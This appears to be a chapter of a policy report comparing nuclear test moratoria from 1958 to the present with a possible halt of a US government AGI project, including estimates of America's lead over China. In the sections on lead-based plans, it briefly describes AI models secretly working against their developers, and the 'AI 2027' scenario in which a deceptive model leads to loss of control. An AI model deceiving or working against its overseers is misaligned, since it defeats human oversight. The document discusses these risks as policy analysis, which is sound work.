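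The United States could not determine with its instruments whether the Soviets were already cheating. On April 19 the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American systems detected a small Soviet test. Six days later, the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had probably not tested, because they would have considered the political damage from exposure too great. A panel led by the physicist James Fisk was more hopeful about detection. It estimated in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that a monitoring system could have a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting underground explosions of one to two kilotons if three more years of research went as planned.

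The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing, and that the Fisk panel recommended doing so if the Geneva talks did not make timely progress. At a meeting in May, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that new tests would make the stockpile cheaper and more effective. But scientists and defense officials mainly felt that the country could not risk standing still when it did not know what others would do. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote that the military case rested less on what the United States would gain by testing than on the growing risk that the Soviets would test secretly if it did not. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the same reasoning in earlier decisions about the bomb, when supporters of a new weapon did not have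 to show that it was worth having because they could always point to the need to stay ahead.

Despite the laboratories' reputation for lobbying, correspondence from the spring of 1961 in the ICAAD archive shows them planning on the assumption that the moratorium would continue. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, was mostly worried that his weapons budget was about $2 million short of what the laboratory needed. Others had opposed the halt. Edward Teller, who had directed the Livermore laboratory, had fought it from the start, and in November 1960 an AEC commissioner had publicly called for underground tests to resume early.

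In early June, Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna, where Khrushchev renewed a threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside East Germany, and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Back in Washington, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was now "how to break it off so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". A technical panel that reported to Kennedy that summer saw no urgent need for tests and expected the United States to keep some technological superiority for a while without them. At the end of July, Kennedy nevertheless decided to prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962". In early August, he told the National Security Council that the country should clearly resume testing "fairly soon", although the United Nations was a serious problem. On August 8, the White House asked the AEC for a standby test plan.

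Soviet leaders had reached the same point sooner. CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate from the week after tests resumed, dated the decision to late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites. It attributed the decision to military needs, above all research on missile defense, and to Khrushchev's desire to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame, but by July or August that did not appear imminent. The estimate is informed guesswork about a closed government, but the military motive it gave agrees with what Soviet diplomats said afterward. Semyon Tsarapkin, their chief negotiator in Geneva, argued that the Soviet Union had resumed testing because the United States was ahead and could not be allowed to stay ahead.

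Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, dates the decision earlier. He recalls in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the scientists at a meeting on July 10 that tests would resume in the fall. Sakharov passed him a note warning that new tests would favor the United States and endanger the test ban talks. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others for meddling in politics, and the preparations went on. Sakharov had as much technical standing as anyone in the Soviet program, but he had no vote on whether to resume testing. Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority rule is meant to give doubters like him the power to block the next step.

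The Soviet news agency TASS announced the decision to resume testing on the evening of August 30, Washington time. American officials already knew through intelligence channels, and the White House responded about two hours after the announcement (State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The first explosion followed on September 1, and American acoustic sensors detected it almost immediately. On September 3, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere. On September 5, after the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume. He later told his ambassador to the United Nations that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times" and left the United States no choice.

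The reply was feeble. Kennedy had wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which analysts put at 100 to 150 kilotons, but the explosion on September 15 yielded only 2.6 kilotons. McDonnell adds that the series had little scientific value because the AEC had put it together in a hurry and without good instruments. Notes in ICAAD's *DMA Central File* help explain why. Between June 1960 and early 1961, the AEC had no budget for test readiness at its Nevada site, only for research on detecting other countries' explosions. It had estimated that getting ready would take two to 18 months, depending on the test.

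American figures for the Soviet series vary. At a press conference in February 1962 Kennedy spoke of "40 to 50 tests" (Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*), and a month later of more than 40, while Time's *The Atom The Grimmest Meeting* reported more than 50. These were counts of the tests American sensors had detected, rounded for the public. A catalogue that Russia's atomic energy ministry published in 1996 lists 59 Soviet tests for 1961, all of them after August, so the American figures were too low rather than contradictory. The largest explosion, on October 30, tested a reduced version of a 100-megaton design. Kennedy's address gives its yield as 58 megatons, and most histories give 50. Khrushchev had announced a 50-megaton test in advance, and the higher number was an American estimate made from a distance.

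### Kennedy's case against another uninspected halt

On March 2, 1962, Kennedy announced on television that the United States would resume atmospheric testing in late April. His address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), carefully assesses the damage done by the broken moratorium. Kennedy did not claim that the Soviets had overtaken the United States. He said their tests had given them a mass of data, which they could study over the next two or three years to prepare another series. If the West stood still in the meantime, that series might give them a dangerous advantage.

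Kennedy feared that the Soviets could repeat the cycle of negotiating, preparing in secret during a moratorium, testing in a burst, and then proposing another moratorium while they analyzed the results. He therefore promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg had already written a letter in October 1961 opposing a return to an uncontrolled moratorium (State Department Office of the Historian, *October 1961*).

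Some people had suggested another halt during which the United States would stay constantly ready to test, so that the Soviets would gain little by breaking the halt. Kennedy said that the government had studied this and found it impossible. He argued that top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, especially in a free society where they could choose other work, and that large laboratories could not stay fully alert while waiting for another country to break its word. If he was right, a long halt harms an open society more than a closed one, even when both fully observe it.

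The recent record gave him some support. Nearly eight months passed between the first Soviet test and the first American test in the atmosphere on April 25, though Kennedy's own reluctance caused part of that delay. But the government had chosen not to budget for readiness, and another could choose differently. The political problem was harder. Visible preparations to end a halt look like bad faith while the halt is in force, so officials put them off. In the spring of 1960, for example, AEC officials had drafted a letter saying that recent events made it "inappropriate" to submit specific proposals for early testing.

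A halted AGI project would probably lose readiness more slowly than a nuclear test site. Its researchers could work on safety with the same chips and models, and they could start new experiments without the months of drilling that a test site needs. But the people who specialize in training larger models would have little to do, and private companies would be eager to hire them.

Kennedy's advisers were also divided over the decision. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, thought tests in the atmosphere would be useful but did not believe national security would suffer without them. In the address, Kennedy presented the United States as having negotiated in good faith until the Soviets deceived it, and left out that he had been looking for a way to end the talks since June. He offered to call off the tests if the Soviets signed a treaty with effective inspection before the tests were due to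 begin. They did not, and the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere only after the treaty of 1963.

### Why it lasted and why it ended

McDonnell explains the moratorium's success and failure by three conditions. Rivals are more likely to cooperate when they do not expect either side to gain an advantage, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. In his account, all three conditions held reasonably well in 1958 but had broken down by the summer of 1961.

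Relative advantage explains the moratorium's end better than its beginning. McDonnell writes in one place that American experts could not agree in 1958 on which side a halt would favor, and in another that the United States clearly stood to gain more. The second claim makes the Soviet offer puzzling. Moscow may have had other aims that partly explain it. State Department analysts suspected at the time that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep more countries from getting the bomb while giving up little itself. But a halt that froze an American lead gave the Soviets a growing reason to leave, and Tsarapkin later said as much. The rival in the worked example had the same motive. In a 1961 paper in the collection of the State Department Office of the Historian, American officials warned that if both sides resumed testing, the Soviets would get a new chance to overtake the United States without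 the risk of testing in secret.

The evidence that leaders thought long-term at first and short-term later is weaker. Eisenhower wanted to slow the arms race, but a moratorium had also attracted him since 1954 partly because it would put the Russians "on the spot". By early 1959 his officials were already focused on who would take the blame. The moratorium nevertheless lasted until 1961, which suggests that short-term thinking alone was not enough to end it.

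Fear of being blamed for ending the moratorium seems to have kept it going. Eisenhower's advisers kept putting off new tests because of world opinion, and so did Kennedy in August 1961. An American intelligence estimate from early that year predicted that even if the United States resumed testing first, the Soviet Union would probably hold off for a while to exploit the propaganda advantage (State Department Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*). For about 20 months after the American commitment expired, each government waited for the other to go first. The wait ended when Khrushchev decided that looking dangerous over Berlin was more useful than looking peaceful. This kind of restraint depends on an audience that both sides want to impress. Such an audience existed in the 1950s because people everywhere could understand fallout and feared it. It is much less certain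 that a dispute over an AI model's test results would create similar pressure.

McDonnell gives the most weight to the third condition, the ease of hiding a violation. It did much to prevent a treaty, since the Hardtack II data persuaded the Americans to demand more inspections than the Soviets would accept. It also weakened support for the halt in Washington, as Komer's memo shows. But the fear of hidden tests was much stronger than the evidence for them. The Russian catalogue lists no tests between November 3, 1958, and September 1, 1961. It comes from the government that did the testing and cannot rule out very small experiments, but nothing in the American documents shows that the Soviets held a secret weapons test.

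Monitoring also worked on the day the halt ended. The Soviet government announced its decision publicly, and American sensors detected the first explosion almost immediately. Better seismographs would not have deterred a government that had decided to test openly. They also could not have given the Americans advance warning, because the months of preparation at the Soviet test sites caused no tremors. The moratorium did not forbid such preparation, and by August 1961 the United States was starting its own.

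## Later nuclear test halts and the terms on which they held

In March 1962 Kennedy promised never to offer another uninspected moratorium. Fifteen months later he offered one, and within eight weeks the offer led to a treaty that is still in force. He could do this because the new halt covered much less than the one that collapsed in 1961. Later halts also varied in how long they were meant to last, what would justify resuming, and what weapons scientists could do in the meantime.

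### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada while American, British and Soviet diplomats discussed a test ban in Washington and New York. Two of the three sentences in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) are about resuming. They say that the United States would stay ready to test at any time and had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". The talks broke down within a week, and the tests went ahead in February.

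The two sides still disagreed on the number of inspections, though the gap had narrowed. According to Burr and Montford, American officials now thought eight to ten a year would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. James Goodby, who worked on the negotiations for the American side, describes the impasse in interviews published by ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy. He says the Americans wanted to know what inspectors would be allowed to do before deciding how many visits they needed, but the Soviets would discuss only the number, which they set at three.

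Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had already drafted a way around the problem. In August 1962 the United States offered the Soviets a choice of two treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but did not cover underground tests. Tests above ground could be detected without inspectors because they would produce fallout. The Soviets rejected both treaties.

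In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. The halt had no inspections and no end date. But a Soviet violation would have been hard to hide, and the United States could continue testing underground in Nevada, so American weapons designers stood to lose little if the Soviets cheated.

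Khrushchev had rejected a limited ban out of hand until late that spring, but he then accepted the idea within weeks. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 21 days after their negotiators met in Moscow. Goodby thinks the pledge reassured Khrushchev, who was bitter that his offer of three inspections had failed, that he was dealing with someone who could speak for the American government. Goodby says the pledge was his own idea, which gives him a reason to rate it highly.

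The treaty has no end date, but a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on conditions that included an active program of underground tests and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success that also helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground tests routine. The treaty stopped the fallout, but the arms race continued, and the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests after signing it.

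### Small steps that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood had published a theory of such moves the year before, called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), which he described as an arms race in reverse. One side announces and then takes a small step to lower tension, as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other side to respond in some form. If the other side responds, the next step can carry more risk. If it doesn't, the first side still keeps making modest gestures for a considerable time, in varied fields such as trade, science and culture, so that its security never depends on a single reply.

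The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated the events of 1963 as a test of this approach. According to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine that reviewed his argument, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after Kennedy's speech. Within ten days the two governments had agreed on a hotline, and the treaty followed. By autumn the exchange had stalled, in Etzioni's account because it had worked too well. The Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, and Washington had to match them or risk souring relations, while West Germany complained and an election year approached.

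The events of 1963 have weaknesses as a test of Osgood's theory, GRIT. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterward and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both governments. Moscow was also quarreling with Beijing, and Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use it to isolate China. Either could explain the Soviet response without Osgood's theory. Both sides also gave up little, since they had just finished the record test series of 1962 and could go on testing underground.

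Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay from the mid-1960s, objected to the strategy's psychological assumptions that officials under stress will answer reason with reason, although they gain little by doing so, and that arms workers will support a policy that threatens their jobs. He still counted the test ban among the strategy's successes. He also thought an initiative was genuine only if it came with no demand for reciprocal action, a standard that Kennedy's conditional pledge would fail. Bidgood, in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, is more confident that Kennedy practiced GRIT and recommends it for US-Russian arms control today.

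Even on the favorable reading, Osgood's method gives little support to a government that begins by halting its AGI project indefinitely. The method starts with small steps, and an indefinite halt would be the riskiest step available. A short halt with a set end, or an offer to share the test results that triggered the gate, would fit better.

### Gorbachev's unanswered halt, 1985–87

On August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests. Mikhail Gorbachev said the halt would last until the end of the year, and offered to extend it if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviets had just completed a busy series of tests, that the United States could not adequately verify a ban, and that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones.

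Gorbachev extended the halt anyway, in January, March, May and August of 1986. The May extension came less than three weeks after the Chernobyl disaster, and the August one carried the halt to January 1, 1987. In December the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on February 3, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26. The Soviet halt had lasted almost 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

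The short extensions let Gorbachev risk only a few months at a time and ask the United States at each renewal to stop testing too. They also made it more obvious each time that it had not. By tying the Soviet resumption to the next American test, he at least made Washington share the blame for it, which neither side had managed to do to the other in 1961.

The halt achieved more through scientists than through diplomats. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that seismologists from each country would set up instruments near the other's main test site. By July, American scientists were recording near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors, but it probably accepted the seismologists more readily because the site was idle and they had no Soviet tests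 to record. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites in a joint experiment, and by 1990 they had agreed on detailed procedures for verifying limits on underground tests.

Gorbachev followed Osgood's rules more closely than Kennedy had. He announced the halt publicly, invited the Americans to join, and kept it up for 19 months although they did not reciprocate. Scholars disagree about how much such moves achieved. *Gorbachev and GRIT*, a paper from the research organization RAND, questions whether arms control succeeded because of his unilateral actions or in spite of them. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that GRIT helped end the military conflict, partly by making each side more open to the other, but adds that the Cold War was about more than weapons. The testing halt is fairly clear evidence that a leading rival can continue its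 own program throughout a long unilateral halt.

### The American halt since 1992

Congress started the longest American halt by attaching limits on testing to an energy appropriations act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on October 2, 1992, although he objected to the limits. The last American test had taken place nine days earlier. Gorbachev had already announced another one-year halt in October 1991, and France had suspended its tests in April 1992.

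The law stopped all tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to make warheads safer, until the end of September 1996. After that date it prohibited tests unless another country tested. President Clinton carried out none of the 15. He extended the halt in July 1993 on the understanding that other countries would also refrain, and kept to it when China tested that October.

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which met the law's condition for resuming US tests. No president has acted on it, even after North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017. Meeting the condition allowed the United States to test but gave it no strong reason to.

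The government had removed much of the reason to test by paying for a substitute. The laboratories now study aging warheads with supercomputers, giant lasers and X-ray machines. They also run subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the laboratory directors report whether the warheads are still safe and reliable without testing. The program costs billions of dollars a year. It also answers Kennedy's objection that a long halt would drive good scientists away.

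The halt also favors the United States. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, noted in a speech on October 9, 2026, that the United States had carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear explosions (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). If everyone resumed testing, the countries with less data would learn the most. Specialists make this argument in Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025).

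No treaty in force requires the United States to continue the halt. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes the result as a kind of limbo, in which most of the world observes an informal ban.

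On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests the weapons, not the Department of War, and that some listeners thought he meant testing missiles. The energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions. By late September 2026, the United States had not resumed testing and Trump had not repeated the announcement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In conference remarks published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball agreed that the administration had taken no active steps that year, but said he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

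Work that a halt exempts can keep causing suspicion decades after the halt begins, as the current dispute over explosions small enough to resemble permitted experiments shows. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of a very low-yield test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. Monitoring stations recorded a seismic event on the day of the alleged test, but the Arms Control Association considers the data inconclusive. The CTBT provides for short-notice inspections that could help settle such cases, but only once it is in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pushing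 for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China.

### What the terms changed

| Halt | What stopped | End date | What would allow resumption | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's pledge, June 1963 | Atmospheric tests | None | An atmospheric test by another state | Underground tests |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | None | Extraordinary events, with three months' notice | Underground tests |
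| Soviet halt, 1985–87 | All tests | Renewed for short periods | In the final version, the next American test | Weapons design and laboratory work |
| American halt since 1992 | All tests | Nine months at first, now open-ended | Under the 1992 law, a foreign test after September 1996 | Simulation and subcritical experiments |

The halts without an end date lasted longer, but probably because they were easier to keep, not because they were open-ended. In 1963 the weapons designers could move their work underground, and after 1992 they could move much of it into laboratories. Gorbachev's scientists had no comparable simulation program, and their main rival was still testing. The American halt began with a nine-month limit, and presidents extended it as they came to believe that the country could manage without tests. A temporary halt can therefore become a lasting one if the government uses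 the time to reduce its need to resume.

Conditions for resuming tests seem to have mattered less than the interests of the states that set them. India's 1998 tests met a US condition for resuming, but the United States did not resume. Khrushchev had broken the earlier moratorium while the Western powers were still observing it.

### How AI training differs from nuclear testing

Kennedy's solution in 1963 was to ban the tests that other countries could see. No kind of AI training is obviously as visible as a nuclear test in the atmosphere. A nuclear explosion releases debris or shakes the ground, which instruments in another country can detect, whereas a data center looks much the same from outside whatever it is running. A ban on only the most visible training could also push the work toward methods that need less compute or sites that are easier to hide, as the 1963 treaty pushed testing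 underground.

A delay of a few months also matters much more in an AGI race than it did in nuclear testing. The United States could wait nearly eight months before resuming atmospheric tests in 1962 because its existing weapons still deterred an attack. By 1992 it had a mature arsenal that older designs could sustain for decades. For the American AGI project with an eight-month lead over China, the same delay would use up the whole lead. Test halts are therefore weak evidence that a government would tolerate the same delay in a race it expected to finish soon.

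As in 1958, no weapons program's own safety check triggered any of these halts. After 1992, evidence of a safety problem became a possible reason to resume testing. The first Trump administration promised not to test "unless necessary to ensure the safety and effectiveness" of the arsenal, so a serious fault in a warhead would have strengthened the case for ending the halt. Under a safety gate, such a fault is supposed to be a reason to stay stopped, and no nuclear power has tried that approach under pressure from a rival.

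Simulation is meant to ensure that the United States never needs another nuclear test, while safety research during an AI halt is meant to let the project resume training. The rival therefore has to expect that the halt will end, and that the side that stopped may by then understand better how to build the next model.

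## How much time a lead buys

A lead over China could give the American project time to halt. If the project is eight months ahead when a gate is triggered, it can stop, spend some of those months on the safety problem, and resume while still in first place. China does not have to agree to the halt or even know about it. A secured lead is therefore the simplest answer to the fear of losing the race, and several well-known plans for American AGI depend on one.

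### Plans that rely on a lead

In "Situational Awareness", the 2024 essay series in which he predicted a government AGI project, Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into a year or less. He thought this would be the most dangerous period of development. He argued that a project with a lead of a year or two could use part of it for extra safety work during that period, while one with a lead of a month or two would have to rush through. He therefore regarded keeping American secrets from China as a safety measure as well as a military one.

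Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts plans from A to D by how much time the people in charge can and will spend on safety. In Plan D, the leading developer may keep training more capable models whatever its safety staff think. Plans A and B assume enough government support to gain extra time, for example through international agreements or sabotage of rivals. Plan C falls between these. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a rough draft of Plan C by Greenblatt and a colleague. The plan assumes that a responsible company leads by one to 12 months and would accept delays that hurt it. It would also suit a government that wanted to minimize the risk without losing to China or sabotaging it, which is close to the position of a state project with a safety gate.

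Under the Plan C roadmap, the developer keeps making its models more capable until they can take over both AI research and safety research, and only then pauses. By that point the models can do much of the safety work themselves, so each month of the pause achieves more. However, the developer has to use models that may already be secretly working against it. The roadmap accepts some added risk of losing control early on in return for more time at the end. The pause uses up most of the lead, and the rest is kept so that the AI systems have time to proceed carefully once they take charge of developing their successors.

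"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows the same choice to two different endings. A fictional American company finds evidence that its best model is deceiving it, while a Chinese rival that stole an earlier model is about two months behind. An oversight committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, it does so with some quick fixes, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read.

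In the slower ending, the leader has a two-month lead, and the president also gives it computing power taken from other American companies, which helps it stay ahead. A story is not evidence of what a real committee would do, but this one evidently treats two months as not enough on its own.

### Usable lead

A government would be unwise to use its whole lead on a halt. Its estimate of the lead may be wrong, restarting takes time, and the work after the halt may need as much care as the work before it. The usable lead is the estimated lead minus a reserve for all three.

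Suppose analysts estimate that the United States is four to ten months ahead, and the government wants to keep three months in reserve. The usable lead is then one to seven months. In the opening example, the safety staff thought the repair might take six weeks or two years. A six-week repair would fit unless the usable lead were near the low end of that range, but a two-year repair would far exceed even the high end.

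The width of the estimate is also a problem. A president who planned around the midpoint, a lead of seven months, would halt for four months and keep three in reserve. If the true lead was 10 months, the project would resume six months ahead, and could have done three more months of safety work without using its reserve. If the true lead was four months, it would resume level with China, with no reserve left.

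The lead also depends on how fast the rival moves during the halt, because it is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. Some illustrative changes have large effects:

| What changes | Lead (months) | Usable lead with a 3-month reserve (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 to 10 | 1 to 7 |
| The rival works 50% faster | 2.7 to 6.7 | 0 to 3.7 |
| AI doubles the rival's pace once it is halfway to catching up | 3 to 7.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
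| The rival steals a two-month-old model and then matches the leader's earlier pace | About 2 | 0 |
| The rival works at half speed | 8 to 20 | 5 to 17 |

Theft does the most damage because it removes the usable lead, however large it was. A rival speeding up does less damage, but it can still leave the government unable to tell whether it has any time to halt.

AI-automated research can lengthen or shorten a lead. If the leader's models triple its pace for four months, it does work that would take a rival without such models a year. Once the rival has similar models, it closes the remaining gap much faster. The same technology also speeds up safety research, so a short halt with capable AI assistants might achieve more than a long one without them, provided the project can trust their work. It would not have that trust if signs of deception had triggered the gate.

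The roadmap adds an exception to the rule that poor security makes halting harder. If China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods, an early American slowdown would barely shrink the American lead, because new leaks would slow too. The United States could then move at roughly the speed China would manage by itself. But this works only for secrets China does not yet have. If China had already copied the model at the gate, it could keep building on it throughout the halt.

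### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmark tests into a single index and uses it to measure how long Chinese models have taken to match the scores of American models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the average gap was seven months, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier during that period was American.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. This is only a rough guide to China's position, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed too. The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that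 pace eight points would take about seven months. The most likely explanation for the shorter gap is that the frontier sped up in 2026.

In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing center, estimated from its own tests that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. CAISI fitted these estimates to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then drew trend lines for each country and compared them.

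V4 was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used private questions. On one of those two, which tests rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public competition mathematics test, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. A developer may have trained its model on public questions or similar material, so the private tests are better evidence of general ability. However, there are only two of them, and CAISI, which picked them, is an agency of one of the competing governments.

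Small percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. Converting such a gap into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising. The gap also shrinks when both countries' models near the maximum score, as in the mathematics test, even if one would be far ahead on harder questions.

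The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot on July 16 showed how quickly opinions about the gap between American and Chinese AI can change. The model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages and interfaces, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release undercut the belief that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models got through 28.5. When asked to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in about 20.

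The two results are compatible, since a model can be ahead at designing web pages and well behind at hacking. A government judging whether its lead is long enough to allow a halt needs to compare the abilities that would decide the race, above all the ability to do AI research, and web design is a poor guide to that. The joint evaluation gave no overall gap in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 to be at least four months behind and probably six. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", apparently meaning that each month now brings more progress.

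Taken together, the measurements support the range of four to 10 months in the example reasonably well. They do not narrow it much.

### What public measurements miss

All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let outsiders test. A developer may finish a model months before anyone else sees it, and the delay can differ between countries. Suppose American companies hold their models for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. If the measured gap is seven months, the true lead is 10. If Chinese companies held their models longer than American companies did, the true lead would be smaller than the measured gap.

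Both sides show signs of such delays. In the United States, vetted organizations got GPT-5.6 before the public did. In November 2026, China's Z.AI was working on a much larger flagship model that outsiders knew about mainly through unnamed sources. A state AGI project would make the problem worse, because it might never release anything. Its leaders would know their own position precisely but would have to estimate the rival's from intelligence reports, and a Chinese state project would be just as secretive.

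A second problem is that the measurements show how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model can do now, while a president considering a halt needs to know how long China would take to reach the American project's present capability. The two figures match only if China repeats the American pace. Similarly, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

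How much time an American lead provides depends on where Chinese capability comes from. Some is homegrown, from China's own chips, researchers and data. Some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, is especially relevant. If Chinese developers relied heavily on it, they would slow down when the newest American models stayed inside a halted project, but if they relied on their own research, they would continue at almost the same pace. Observers cannot distinguish the two cases from benchmark scores, because a distilled model and a homegrown one can get the same score.

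The Manhattan Project shows that misjudging a rival can have serious consequences. The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939 feared a German bomb, and many who joined the project believed the race was close. But the German army had decided by 1942 that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. German physicists continued a small research program and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg.

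For more than two years, then, the United States had a far larger lead over Germany than it knew, and any safety work that the project skipped to beat the Germans was skipped needlessly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, later made the opposite error when he thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviets took four, with help from spies inside the American program. A government that underestimated its lead would refuse a halt it had time for, and one that overestimated its lead would halt for too long.

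### Securing the lead with chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued for these controls before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States could control. By his figures, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and companies probably made around 100 times as many of them.

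Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, so its testimony comes from an interested party. Chhabra did acknowledge that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over 10 times the American increase, and had a large supply of engineers. He thought compute was the only major ingredient in which China meaningfully lagged. If he is right, the American lead depends heavily on one advantage, which China is working hard to remove.

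Evidence that the controls work is mixed. The gap did not clearly widen in the years after they began, and by most measures, it appears to have narrowed since early 2025. Chhabra replies that the right comparison is with a world without controls, in which China might have caught up already, but nobody can observe that world. Chinese companies also had ways around the rules, including renting American chips in data centers outside China, so the record is weak evidence about what tighter controls could do.

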